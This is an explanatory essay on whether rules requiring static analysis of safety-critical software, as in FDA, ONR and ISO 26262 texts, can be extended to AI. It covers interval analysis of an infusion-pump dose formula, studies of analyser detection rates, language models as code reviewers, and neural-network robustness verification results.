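# Required static analysis in medical, nuclear and automotive software, and whether rules can name analysis methods for AI

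## The three requirements and the question they raise

Static analysis means examining a program's code without running it. A person can do it by reading the code, though the term usually refers to software tools that search code for errors. It matters for safety because some errors appear only under rare conditions that ordinary testing may never produce. A US medical regulator, a UK nuclear regulator and an international standards organisation all name static analysis among the things they expect from developers of safety-critical software.

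The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. In its 2014 guidance on infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and other fluids to a patient at a controlled rate, the FDA recommended that manufacturers provide a static analysis of all the software in the pump system. A manufacturer may take a different approach if that approach satisfies the law.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is the UK's nuclear safety regulator. Its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), includes static analysis in both the developer's own checks and a separate examination by people independent of the supplier. The guide mainly covers systems that act when a fault threatens a release of radiation. Operators may depart from it if they can justify doing so.

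The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO 26262, a voluntary standard for electrical and electronic systems in production road vehicles. Its software part, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), recommends static analysis among other methods. The strength of each recommendation depends on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which grades the required rigour from A (lowest) to D (highest).

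### How strongly the three texts bind

People often describe these texts as mandates. In a blog post about the testing FDA expects of device makers, Synopsys, which sold code-analysis tools, put "mandates" in brackets right after "recommendations". The expectation does feel like a mandate to developers, but legally it is not one. The difference matters to anyone who wants to copy these rules for AI, because they could mistake a recommendation for a legal requirement.

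Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Good guidance practices* (2019), FDA guidance binds neither companies nor the agency, and FDA may not use words such as "shall" or "must" in it except to describe an existing legal duty. But FDA employees may depart from guidance only with appropriate justification and a supervisor's agreement, so it works as the default for someone reviewing a pump. The ONR guide directs inspectors, and operators encounter it through them. ONR describes the UK's nuclear regulatory system as "non-prescriptive": a licensed site's legal duty is to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, and an operator who omits static analysis has to show that the safety objectives are still met, if necessary through other measures that compensate. ISO has no power to make anyone follow ISO 26262, which gains legal force only where a regulation or contract refers to it. The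 cover of a related draft, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2023), mentions the possibility of such references.

The two regulators' texts still carry weight because each is tied to a binding legal duty. A company that wants to sell a new infusion pump generally has to satisfy FDA that the pump is as safe and effective as one already on the market. A nuclear operator has to satisfy ONR that it has reduced risk far enough. In both cases the law sets the required result, and a non-binding text lists static analysis as part of the expected evidence. A developer who leaves it out has to justify the omission, which for most developers is probably harder than running the analysis.

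### The terms, with two examples

Suppose an infusion pump has to convert a prescribed dose into a flow rate. A simplified version of the calculation, in the programming language C, might be one line:

`rate = dose * weight * 60 / concentration;`

The dose is in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, the weight in kilograms and the concentration in micrograms per millilitre. The 60 converts minutes to hours, so the result is in millilitres per hour. This line is source code, which FDA's *Glossary of Computer System Software Development Terminology* (1995) defines as the human-readable version of the instructions that cause a computer to perform a task.

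For a dose of 5, a patient of 70 kilograms and a concentration of 1,600, the pump computes about 13 millilitres per hour, which is correct. Suppose the pump's small processor stores whole numbers in 16 bits, so the largest it can hold is 32,767. The intermediate product is 21,000 at a dose of 5, which fits, but 42,000 at a dose of 10, which is too large. On most such processors the stored value would wrap round to a negative number, and the pump would compute a negative flow rate.

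Dynamic testing means running the software on chosen inputs and checking what it does. Tests with doses of 5 and 7 give the right answer, and only a high enough dose or a heavy enough patient exposes the fault. A static analysis tool analyzes the line of code without running it. Given the permitted ranges of dose and weight, it can calculate how large their product might become and warn that it may exceed the limit.

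A specification is a statement of what the software must do, precise enough to check against. Here it would give the formula, the permitted range of each input and the accuracy required of the result. Some faults, such as a number overflowing its storage, can be recognized without a specification because no programmer wants them. But if the programmer had forgotten the 60, the code would run without error and deliver one sixtieth of the intended rate, and only a comparison with the specification would reveal the fault.

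The results of such checks go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. FDA recommends one for infusion pumps, and ONR's inspectors assess one for nuclear facilities. FDA divides it into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim might be that the pump never delivers more than the programmed dose. The argument would list the ways the pump could exceed that dose and explain why each is under control. A static analysis report would be one piece of evidence that arithmetic overflow is not one of those ways.

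The other example is a car's pedestrian detector. It is a learned component, a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. Like most learned components, it is a neural network. It takes a camera image as a grid of numbers, passes it through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a list of places in the image where a person may be, each with a score. The network multiplies by numbers called weights, and a detector commonly has millions of them. Developers collected images in which people had marked the pedestrians, and a training program adjusted the weights step by step until the network's output came close to the marks.

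### Naming a method and setting an outcome

Rules for safety evidence can take either of two forms. A named-method requirement specifies the analysis the developer should perform. FDA's recommendation of static analysis for pump software has this form, though it is not binding. An outcome requirement sets the result and leaves the method to the developer. Examples would be a rule that the delivered dose must stay within, say, 5 percent of the programmed dose, or a rule that a detector must miss no more than a stated fraction of pedestrians.

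In practice regulators combine them. The ONR guide, for example, names static analysis and also links each class of safety system to a probability that the system fails when it is needed. For the most important class, that probability is usually 1 in 10,000, which ONR also considers the lowest that anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system using current techniques.

That figure is hard to demonstrate by testing alone. If a system fails on a fraction *p* of demands, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 99 percent confidence that *p* is no worse than 1 in 10,000, (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ must fall to 0.01, which takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. ONR quotes the same number. A target ten times stricter would need about 460,000. The calculation holds only if the tests resemble the demands that the system will meet in service.

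ONR therefore wants the case for the software to rest mainly on sound development practice and analysis, with statistical testing in support. It cites IEC 61513, an international nuclear standard, in which software reliability "is usually a qualitative measure". On this reading, naming a method partly makes up for the difficulty of measuring the outcome. It also means that the regulator, rather than the developer, has to know beforehand that the method finds faults that matter. A regulator who sets only an outcome can leave that problem to the developer, but then has to judge whatever evidence the developer brings.

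### What "no source code to analyse" means

A neural network does have source code to analyse, so the common objection to extending static analysis to AI, that there is no such code, is false if taken literally.

Programmers wrote a good deal of ordinary code around the pedestrian detector. This code fetches the image from the camera, shrinks it to the right size, carries out the network's arithmetic, compares each score with a threshold and passes the result to the braking system. Static analysis applies to all of it just as it does to the pump's software. For example, a tool can find a fault that lets the image-loading program write past the end of its memory.

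Nor are the weights hidden from someone who has the file. They are numbers, anyone can print them, and the arithmetic that uses them is known exactly. A typical unit in a network computes

output = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

where the *x* values are its inputs and the *w* values and *b* are numbers fixed by training. A developer could write the whole network out in C as a very long series of such calculations, with every weight as a constant. The result would compile and run, and it would meet the usual definition of source code. A static analysis tool could check it for overflow.

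The network has no human-written statement of its decision rules. A reviewer of the pump can check the line that computes the rate against the specification, but no line in the detector defines what counts as a pedestrian. A single weight, such as 0.0312, is neither correct nor incorrect on its own, because no programmer chose it to express anything. If the detector misses people pushing bicycles at dusk, the cause is usually spread over many weights. Developers usually change the training data and train the network again, since there is no faulty line to correct.

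A separate difficulty is the lack of a complete specification. The pump has a formula, but nobody has a complete definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixel brightness, which is largely why developers turn to training. So even someone who understood every weight would have nothing complete to compare the network with. An analyst can try to prove that a network satisfies a partial specification, for instance that a slight change in brightness must not make it miss a person it had detected. Such a proof would not show whether the network had recognised the person in the first place.

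The wording of the existing rules would not settle the matter. Beside the familiar definition of static analysis, FDA's glossary gives a broader one, which is evaluating a system or component on the basis of its form, structure, content or documentation. Reading a network's weights fits the broader definition. But if a device contained a learned component, a manufacturer asked for static analysis of "all software" could run a conventional tool over the surrounding code and truthfully report that it had found no defects. The tool would not have examined the learned behaviour, which might be the main source of risk.

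Access is a more practical obstacle, and it also affects ordinary software. ONR notes that static analysis requires access to code, and that nuclear operators who buy ready-made devices need their suppliers' cooperation to get it. A carmaker that buys a pedestrian detector similarly needs its supplier's cooperation to get the weights and training data.

The people who draft the rules face these questions now. The Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026) announced a consultation on the principles that underlie the ONR guide. The consultation closed in September 2026, with the final version of the principles expected in December. Work on the next edition of ISO 26262's software part began in October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. In *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262*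 (2024), the certification company UL Solutions expected that edition to appear in 2027 and to adapt the software part to machine learning. ISO has also prepared a separate document on the safety of AI in vehicles, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*.

The present texts name static analysis as a method for written code. Whether any such text could usefully name an analysis method for learned components depends on what made this workable for software like the pump's dose calculation, and on which of those conditions hold for a component like the pedestrian detector.

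## How static analysis examines source code and how much it finds

Static analysis covers several techniques that differ greatly in what they can establish. The four relevant here, from weakest to strongest, are coding-rule checks, heuristic bug finding, sound analysis and proof against a specification.

### Coding-rule checks

A coding standard restricts how programmers may use a language. The best known for safety-critical software is MISRA C, which began in the British car industry and has spread to other industries. C needs restrictions because its definition leaves the result of some operations open. For example, the language standard does not define the result of shifting a 32-bit number left by 32 places, and some processors leave the number unchanged instead of giving zero. MISRA C bans or limits such operations, as Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill explain in *The MISRA C Coding Standard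 and its Role in the Development* (2018). Code that follows MISRA C is also easier for other tools to analyse.

A rule checker reads the source code and build settings and lists each violation with its file, line and rule number. A violation is not necessarily an error. For example, one rule advises against converting an integer into a memory address, but pump software may have to do this to reach a hardware register. The developer can then keep the code and document why it is necessary and safe. Bagnara and colleagues, whose company sells a checker, describe the process as a guided peer review and distinguish it sharply from bug finding.

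A tool can check many of the rules exactly, because they depend only on things like the names and types of variables. Others depend on what happens when the program runs, such as the rule that a program must not read a variable before giving it a value. In the 2012 edition, 40 of the 173 guidelines are of this second kind. Tools also differ in how many rules they cover. According to Perforce's *MISRA C:2023 Rule Enforcement*, a data sheet for its analyser Klocwork, the tool enforced 154 of the 200 rules in the 2023 edition that static analysis can enforce.

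A rule checker misses any fault that breaks no rule. If the programmer leaves the factor of 60 out of the pump's rate calculation, the line still complies with MISRA C.

### Why no tool can answer every question exactly

Rice's theorem concerns properties of what programs do when they run. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property. Van den Broek's student thesis, *Static Code Analysis In Java*, attributes both false alarms and missed bugs to this theorem.

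No tool can always tell whether a program will ever divide by zero. Suppose one could. If a division by zero is added to the end of a program that uses no division, the new program divides by zero if and only if the original finishes. The tool could therefore tell whether any program without division finishes or runs forever, and Alan Turing's 1936 work shows that no algorithm can do that.

A real pump has finite memory, so in principle someone could check every state it can be in. In practice this rarely helps, because even 100 bytes of memory have more than 10²⁴⁰ possible states.

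Despite the theorem, tools analyse most lines of ordinary code correctly. But every tool will reach code where it cannot determine the answer, and its designers have to decide what it does there. It can report nothing and risk missing a defect, or warn and risk a false alarm. Bagnara and colleagues mention a third option, a separate caution message that lets the reader tell uncertain warnings from definite ones.

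### Heuristic bug finding

Heuristic tools search for patterns that usually indicate a mistake, and mostly report nothing when the evidence is uncertain. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* describes how Bessey, Block and colleagues built one such tool, Coverity. It can check many programming rules because they correspond closely to visible features of source code. For example, a task that locks shared data must later unlock it. The tool can follow the paths through the code from each lock operation and report any path that never reaches an unlock. It looks for errors common to all software, such as memory corruption, and for violations of rules particular to one system, such as calling functions in the wrong order.

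A heuristic tool also takes source code as input, and nobody has to write a specification. It outputs a list of probable errors. Developers who see too many false alarms tend to ignore the tool, so its makers accept that it will miss some real errors. Accepting missed errors was controversial among researchers around 2000 but has since become normal for commercial products, according to a passage from the Coverity paper quoted in AcaWiki's *A few billion lines of code later*. A clean report therefore does not rule out even the kinds of error that the tool looks for.

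### Sound analysis, worked through for the pump

A sound analysis never misses a defect of the kind it covers, provided its assumptions hold, but it also raises false alarms. The usual technique is abstract interpretation, in which the tool works through the program with sets of possible values instead of single values. The simplest sets are intervals, each with a lowest and a highest value.

Here is the pump's calculation again:

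`rate = dose * weight * 60 / concentration;`

Suppose the dose can be anything from 0 to 10, the weight from 1 to 200 and the concentration from 0 to 4,000. This version of the program holds intermediate products in 32 bits, which removes the overflow described earlier. It stores the final rate in tenths of a millilitre per hour, so 13.1 millilitres per hour becomes 131. The stored rate is a 16-bit unsigned number, so it can be at most 65,535.

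The tool multiplies the dose and weight intervals and gets 0 to 2,000. Multiplying by 60 gives 0 to 120,000, and multiplying by ten to convert to tenths gives 0 to 1,200,000, which fits easily in 32 bits. The tool then divides by an interval that includes zero, so it warns of a possible division by zero.

The developer then makes the program refuse any concentration below 10. The tool uses this check to narrow the interval. The largest possible rate is now 120,000 / 10, or 12,000 millilitres per hour. In tenths that is 120,000, which is too large for 16 bits, so the tool warns of an overflow. If the developer raises the minimum concentration to 40, the warning disappears.

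| Permitted concentration | Multiplier in the code | Highest rate (ml/h) | Highest stored value (tenths) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4,000 | 60 | undefined | undefined | warning: division by zero |
| 10 to 4,000 | 60 | 12,000 | 120,000 | warning: overflow |
| 40 to 4,000 | 60 | 3,000 | 30,000 | no warning |
| 40 to 4,000 | 6 | 300 | 3,000 | no warning |

In the third row, the absence of a warning amounts to a proof. A few operations on intervals cover every combination of inputs, and there are about 8.7 million combinations even if all the inputs are whole numbers. The same arithmetic works on a neural network.

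The proof holds only if the ranges are correct. The tool can confirm a range that comes from a check in the program. But an engineer may supply a range by hand, perhaps because another device is supposed to limit the weight, and then the proof does not apply if the program receives a weight of 500.

False alarms arise because intervals discard the connections between variables. Suppose the pump handles two drugs. The first has a concentration as low as 10, but its dose never exceeds 2. The second has a dose as high as 10, but its concentration is never below 40. Their rates can reach 2,400 and 3,000 millilitres per hour, and both fit. A tool that keeps one interval for dose and one for concentration combines the highest dose with the lowest concentration, gets 12,000 and warns of an overflow that cannot happen. The developer can remove the false alarm by having the tool analyse each drug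 separately.

Loops also cause false alarms. If the pump adds to a running total every second, the interval for that total grows with each pass through the loop. To finish, the tool may have to jump to a very wide interval, and it then warns that the total could overflow. To rule out an overflow, it may need a more precise method or a stated limit on the length of an infusion.

In the last row of the table, someone has typed 6 where the formula needs 60, so the patient receives a tenth of the intended dose. The code still passes the analysis, correctly, because the smaller numbers fit in the storage set aside for them. The tool can't detect the error because it was given the ranges of the inputs and the sizes of the stored numbers, but not the right formula.

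It needed no formula to find the division by zero and the overflow, which are wrong in almost any program. AbsInt, which sells a sound analyser called Astrée, says that errors in C such as writing to the wrong memory address can make the whole program unpredictable and so affect every safety function in it. A toolmaker can therefore build a check for such errors once and sell it to manufacturers of pumps, reactor protection systems and cars, without knowing what their programs are supposed to do.

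### Proof against a specification

To catch the wrong multiplier, a tool needs the formula in a form it can use. Programmers can supply it as annotations, which are formal statements attached to the code. Bagnara and colleagues list several annotation languages, including one for the analysis tool Frama-C. For the pump, an annotation might give the permitted range of each input and state that the stored result must equal dose × weight × 600 / concentration, rounded down. (The 600 is the original 60 multiplied by ten, for tenths.)

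The tool turns the code and the annotations into mathematical statements and tries to prove them. With a 6 in the code, the proof must fail, because for a dose of 5, a weight of 70 and a concentration of 1,600, the code stores 13 while the annotation requires 131.

The output is either a proof or a list of statements that the tool could not prove. A failed proof may mean that the code is wrong, or only that the tool needs more information, such as an annotation describing what a loop does.

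This is the strongest of the four techniques, but it covers only what the specification states. A proof that the rate is correct does not show that the pump sounds an alarm when its tube is blocked. If the engineer who wrote the annotation made the same mistake as the programmer, the proof succeeds even though the patient is underdosed. Writing the annotations also takes skilled work, and most annotation languages work with only one tool. In 2018 the MISRA C working group was developing a common language.

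### How much the tools find

Delaitre, Stivalet and colleagues, in a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, suggest judging a tool by the types of bugs it can find, the share of actual bugs it reports and the share of its reports that are correct. The published evidence shows poor results. Most of it concerns heuristic tools, and much of it concerns security vulnerabilities, which are defects that an attacker could exploit.

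Habib and Pradel (*How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?*, 2018) ran three widely used tools on 15 Java projects with 594 known bugs and checked by hand each warning that seemed to match a bug. Together the tools found 4.5 percent of the bugs, a figure quoted in *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (2019). Slightly different versions of the tools' existing checks would have caught some of the missed bugs. Others, much like the pump's wrong multiplier, were specific to the program's purpose and matched no known pattern.

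*How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* reports that the analyser SpotBugs flagged the right line for about 12 percent of bugs confined to a single statement. With all its warnings switched on, SpotBugs also reported more than 200 million other possible bugs, which gives an idea of the false-alarm problem.

C is closer to the software in pumps and cars. Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, tested six tools on 27 programs that contained 192 known vulnerabilities. The best result for a single tool was 53 percent when any warning in any affected function counted as a detection, and 20 percent when the tool had to flag every affected function and name the right class of fault. The best combinations of tools raised those figures to 70 and 31 percent, but flagged about 15 percentage points more of the programs' functions.

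Earlier tests produced much better results because they used artificial bugs. Infer, an analyser from Meta, found 79 percent of the defects in a standard artificial collection. It was among the three weakest tools in the tests by Lipp and colleagues, which used an old version. A toolmaker's advertised detection rate may therefore mean little unless it was measured on real software.

The largest recent study, *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026), suggests that even successful detections may be partly luck. The researchers ran the analysers CodeQL, Infer and Semgrep on 10,000 vulnerable and 10,000 repaired versions of C and C++ code, and found that the number of warnings gave almost no indication of whether the known vulnerability was present. The chance that a randomly chosen vulnerable version had more warnings than a randomly chosen repaired one, counting a tie as half,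 was between 49.5 and 52.6 percent, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Some warnings on repaired code may be correct, since a repair removes one defect and leaves any others in place.

The study also found that every Semgrep run reported success, even though in 79 percent of cases the logs recorded code that the tool could not parse or checks that timed out. A manufacturer could therefore submit a clean report in good faith without having analysed all of its software. A reviewer would need to see the logs as well as the results.

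The best evidence on coding rules comes from two studies at the chipmaker NXP. In *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards*, Boogerd and Moonen (2008) followed the software for a mobile television receiver through 214 versions to test whether lines that broke MISRA C rules were more likely than other lines to need a repair later. About 17 percent of all lines were part of some repair, so a rule was informative only if the lines that broke it were repaired more often than that. Of the 72 rules that the code broke at least once, nine clearly met this test. For 29 rules, no violation was on a line that a repair touched. Because any change to software can introduce a new fault, the researchers concluded that full compliance might have made this software less reliable.

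The result for any single rule is weak, because the code broke several rules only once or twice. But in *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults* (2009), Boogerd and Moonen found a similar overall result in a second project, a larger television component, where 10 of 88 rules predicted faults. Few of these rules had also predicted faults in the first project. Boogerd and Moonen suggest choosing rules to suit each project.

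A fair objection to these studies is that MISRA C exists to prevent errors, and neither team had been following it. The studies therefore could not count mistakes that programmers would have avoided by following the rules from the start, so the main claimed benefit of the standard remains largely unmeasured.

Better rules might help static analysis find more defects. *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2023) summarises a study in which Sahar Mehrpour and Thomas LaToza tried to restate problems that people had found in code reviews as rules. They estimated that static analysis might be able to detect up to three quarters of defects. The estimate covers what rules could express, and present tools find far fewer defects.

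The tools also do not replace testing. *Comparing Bug Finding Tools with Reviews and Tests* (2017), which reports mainly industrial case studies, found that dynamic tests and bug-finding tools detected completely different defects. That is a reason to use both, and a tool with a modest detection rate can still be worthwhile if it finds defects that testing would miss.

These studies provide little evidence about sound analysis. Lipp and colleagues explicitly excluded abstract interpretation, and the other studies mostly tested heuristic tools or rule checkers. A sound tool that works as designed misses no defects of the class it covers, so the useful measurements would be how many false alarms it produces on real safety-critical code and how much work it takes to clear them.

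### AI models that review code

Since 2025 several studies have compared large language models with conventional analysers as reviewers of source code, and the models have usually found more.

*Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (Gnieciak and Szandala, 2025) compares three language models with three conventional analysers on ten C# projects containing 63 planted vulnerabilities. It scores each tool from 0 to 1 on F1, which combines the share of vulnerabilities found with the share of reports that were correct. The language models scored between 0.75 and 0.80, and the conventional analysers between 0.26 and 0.55. Each project had only about 5,000 characters, so a model could read a whole project at once. The models often gave the wrong line for a fault. The researchers recommended using models early in development and keeping rule-based tools for high-assurance checks.

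*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, on complete projects. It compared four conventional analysers, five specialised detectors built on language models and two general coding agents, which can explore a project on their own. The agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, found the largest share of 265 known vulnerabilities. Stronger models have since replaced the ones they ran on, so such agents may find more now.

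False alarms were a problem for both AI and conventional tools. When Li and colleagues ran the tools on 24 active open-source projects and sampled 6,442 warnings, 5,896 were false. The tools differed widely, and the lowest false-alarm rate was 9 percent for C and C++ and 32 percent for Java. One weakness of the study is that Codex, which it was evaluating, helped label the warnings, although people checked samples. Cost was another drawback, as one specialised detector running on an older model cost up to $1,248 per project.

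Smaller studies report conflicting results for language models. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), the free edition of Semgrep found none of four known vulnerabilities in website plugins, while a language model found three, though not on every attempt. But *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) tested open models running on a local server and reported many false alarms and "disastrously low accuracy". Results evidently depend a great deal on which model is used.

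Language models are also less dependable than conventional tools at checking exact rules. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) asked five chatbots to find violations of MISRA C++, the C++ counterpart of MISRA C. One rule forbids certain automatic conversions between signed and unsigned integers, which a conventional tool can detect exactly from the types of the variables. ChatGPT found every violation of this rule in the code it had to check, while Meta's assistant found 4 of 21.

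A model could also sort an analyser's warnings and discard the false alarms. Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested this on four sets of hand-labelled warnings. The best models' F1 scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.96 depending on the set, and having models debate or vote mostly did not help. If a model wrongly dismisses even one real warning from a sound analysis, the guarantee that nothing was missed is lost.

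The comparisons weaken the case for heuristic tools as the main way to find unknown faults. A language model might even detect the pump's wrong multiplier, because its training data may have included the standard infusion formula, but none of these studies tested that kind of error or included a sound analyser. When a sound tool gives no warning, the developer knows which defects are absent and under what assumptions, unlike when a language model reports no problems.

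By the usual definition, a language model that reads code is doing static analysis. So if a rule requires "static analysis" without specifying the technique or which defects must be ruled out, a developer could meet it with a chatbot's review, a list of MISRA violations or a proof that no overflow can occur.

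## What static analysis can show about a trained neural network

A product with a learned component contains a file of weights and the code that runs the network. Its developer also has the code that trained the network. Conventional static analysis works on both kinds of code but reveals little about the network's decisions. Tools that analyse the weights have become much more capable since 2017, but they can check only requirements that someone has managed to write down precisely.

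### The code that runs and trains the network

The code that runs the car's pedestrian detector can fail in the same ways as the pump's code. Code that prepares camera images often divides each pixel value by the spread of values in the image. If mud covers the lens and every pixel has the same value, the spread is zero, and a sound analysis would warn of a division by zero. The detector's arithmetic can also overflow. To save memory, developers often round weights and inputs to whole numbers between −127 and 127, so a product can be as large as 16,129. A 16-bit total can hold two such products but not three, and one unit may add thousands of them.

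The training code usually stays with the developer, but its faults reach the product through the weights. A tool can find a misspelt variable name or a missing file check. It will probably miss a fault that shifts the list of labels by one place, giving each image its neighbour's label. The program then runs normally but produces a bad network. Only someone who knows what the code should do can see the fault, as with the pump's missing factor of 60.

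Even if conventional static analysis found no faults in any of this code, it would reveal little about which pedestrians the detector finds, because the code runs with any weights. If someone replaced the trained weights with random numbers, the detector would be useless, but the analysis would produce almost the same report.

### Bounding a network's output without running it

The weights are open to static analysis too. Consider a tiny network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1. It computes

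*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

The same interval analysis that bounded the pump's flow rate works for this network. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so *h*₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of *h*₂, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. This bound holds for every possible input, and finding it doesn't require running the network on any samples.

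The bound of 2 is correct but loose, because *y* is the distance between *x*₁ and *x*₂, which is never more than 1. To reach 2, *x*₁ would have to be both larger and smaller than *x*₂. Interval analysis does not track this constraint, just as it did not track the link between dose and concentration in the pump with two drugs. If the requirement were that *y* stays below 1.5, the tool would raise a false alarm.

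Splitting the problem into two cases removes the false alarm by showing that *y* never exceeds 1. If *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, then *h*₂ is 0 and *y* equals *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1. If *x*₂ is larger, *h*₁ is 0 and the same argument applies.

Exact solvers split the analysis of a network into cases. Each unit is either on, passing its sum through, or off, giving 0. Once a solver has fixed the state of every unit, the network is a set of linear equations, which are easy to handle. But each extra unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

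Bound propagation avoids much of this splitting by recording how each unit depends on the inputs. When *z* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, the graph of max(0, *z*) never rises above the straight line (*z* + 1)/2, which joins its two ends. So *h*₁ is at most (*z* + 1)/2, and by the same reasoning *h*₂ is at most (−*z* + 1)/2. When the tool adds the two bounds, *z* cancels and leaves 1, the exact limit on *h*₁ + *h*₂, so it doesn't need to consider separate cases.

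In larger networks, the straight-line bounds are usually somewhat loose, and the looseness builds up from layer to layer. Leading tools therefore compute linear bounds first and, if these do not settle the question, split the problem in two and compute tighter bounds for each half.

### Robustness verification

These methods are mainly used for robustness verification, which means proving that a network's output stays acceptable for every input within a stated range. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives a standard definition, under which a network is δ-locally robust at an input **x** if it assigns the same label to every input whose values each differ from those of **x** by at most δ.

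A robustness proof covers far more inputs than testing can. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number can go up one brightness step, go down one or stay the same, there are more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ possible images, and the proof covers all of them.

Katz and colleagues also proved that checking such properties is NP-complete for networks built from units like those above, so no known method is fast for every network. Their solver, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear constraints. It lets a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, then repairs these inconsistencies one at a time. It splits a unit into its on and off cases only after five repairs to that unit have failed to resolve the inconsistency. On networks with 300 units, it never split more than a fraction of them.

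The size of the input range, δ, can greatly affect how long the analysis takes, and it can also change the result. For one input to an aircraft collision-avoidance network, Reluplex proved robustness in 6 seconds with δ at 0.01, but needed about four hours with δ at 0.1. For another input, it proved robustness at 0.025 and found a counterexample at 0.05. A counterexample is a specific input that breaks the requirement, so a developer can run the network on it and see the failure.

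### How much current tools can prove

An annual competition measures progress in neural network verification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 tools. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses many more for a wrong answer.

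The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation with splitting. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Average time limits ran from about 20 seconds to 20 minutes per problem. The table gives its results on seven of the 24 groups of problems.

| Network | Weights | Average time limit (seconds) | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
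|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 100 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifier, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 100 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Reduced object detector | – | 300 | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Indoor object classifiers, moving camera | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 210 | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
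| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 1,200 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The overall figure of 94 percent somewhat overstates the tools' ability. Almost a third of the problems came from one group of text classifiers with about 4,000 weights each. α,β-CROWN settled all of those and 91 percent of the rest. Researchers also proposed the problems themselves, sometimes after removing the easy ones, so neither percentage predicts how often a proof would succeed on a commercial product.

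Size alone does not determine whether a tool succeeds. α,β-CROWN settled every problem for VGG-16, which has 138 million weights, but only 62 percent of those for two vision transformers about two thousand times smaller. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models and many recent vision systems, use operations that are more complicated than max(0, *x*) and harder to bound. The researchers who supplied the transformers had already cut them to two or three layers to make verification feasible. These transformers classified only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly, and the property being checked allowed each pixel value to change by only one brightness step out of 255.

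The object detector is the closest of these to the car's pedestrian detector. It is a much smaller version of YOLO, a widely used design, and takes images of only 52 by 52 pixels. The property requires that at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence, however the image changes within the permitted range. α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 problems. A carmaker could state the same property for a real detector, although that network would be far larger and take much bigger images.

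The networks did much worse on traffic signs. No tool proved robustness for any of the 45 problems, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36. The most accurate of the three classifiers had recognised 96 percent of German test signs correctly. The analysis evidently found robustness failures that test accuracy alone would not reveal.

Small changes to pixel values are a poor model of what happens on a road. A more realistic group of problems concerns whether a classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves. But the example movements are 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees, which is less than a car's camera moves whenever the engine runs.

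Developers can train networks to make proofs easier, but these networks are less accurate. The competition included such networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One classified 84 percent of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that for 66 percent the classification was both correct and robust to changes of two brightness steps. For a similar network and changes of eight steps, the figures were 57 and 35 percent. Ordinary networks classify well over 90 percent of the same images correctly. A rule that required robustness proofs might therefore lead manufacturers to use networks that make more mistakes on unaltered images.

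### How far to trust a proof

Verification tools have faults of their own. In the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, had 94 such results. α,β-CROWN had one, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, designed to catch tools that wrongly report proofs.

Without a set like that, a faulty tool can appear to perform very well. A tool named ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer problems, far more than the overall winner. But the researchers who supplied those problems had removed most cases with a known counterexample, so few of the remaining problems could expose a false proof, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems. A regulator who accepts proofs as evidence would need some form of tool qualification, which means showing that an analysis tool can be trusted for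 the way its results are used. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

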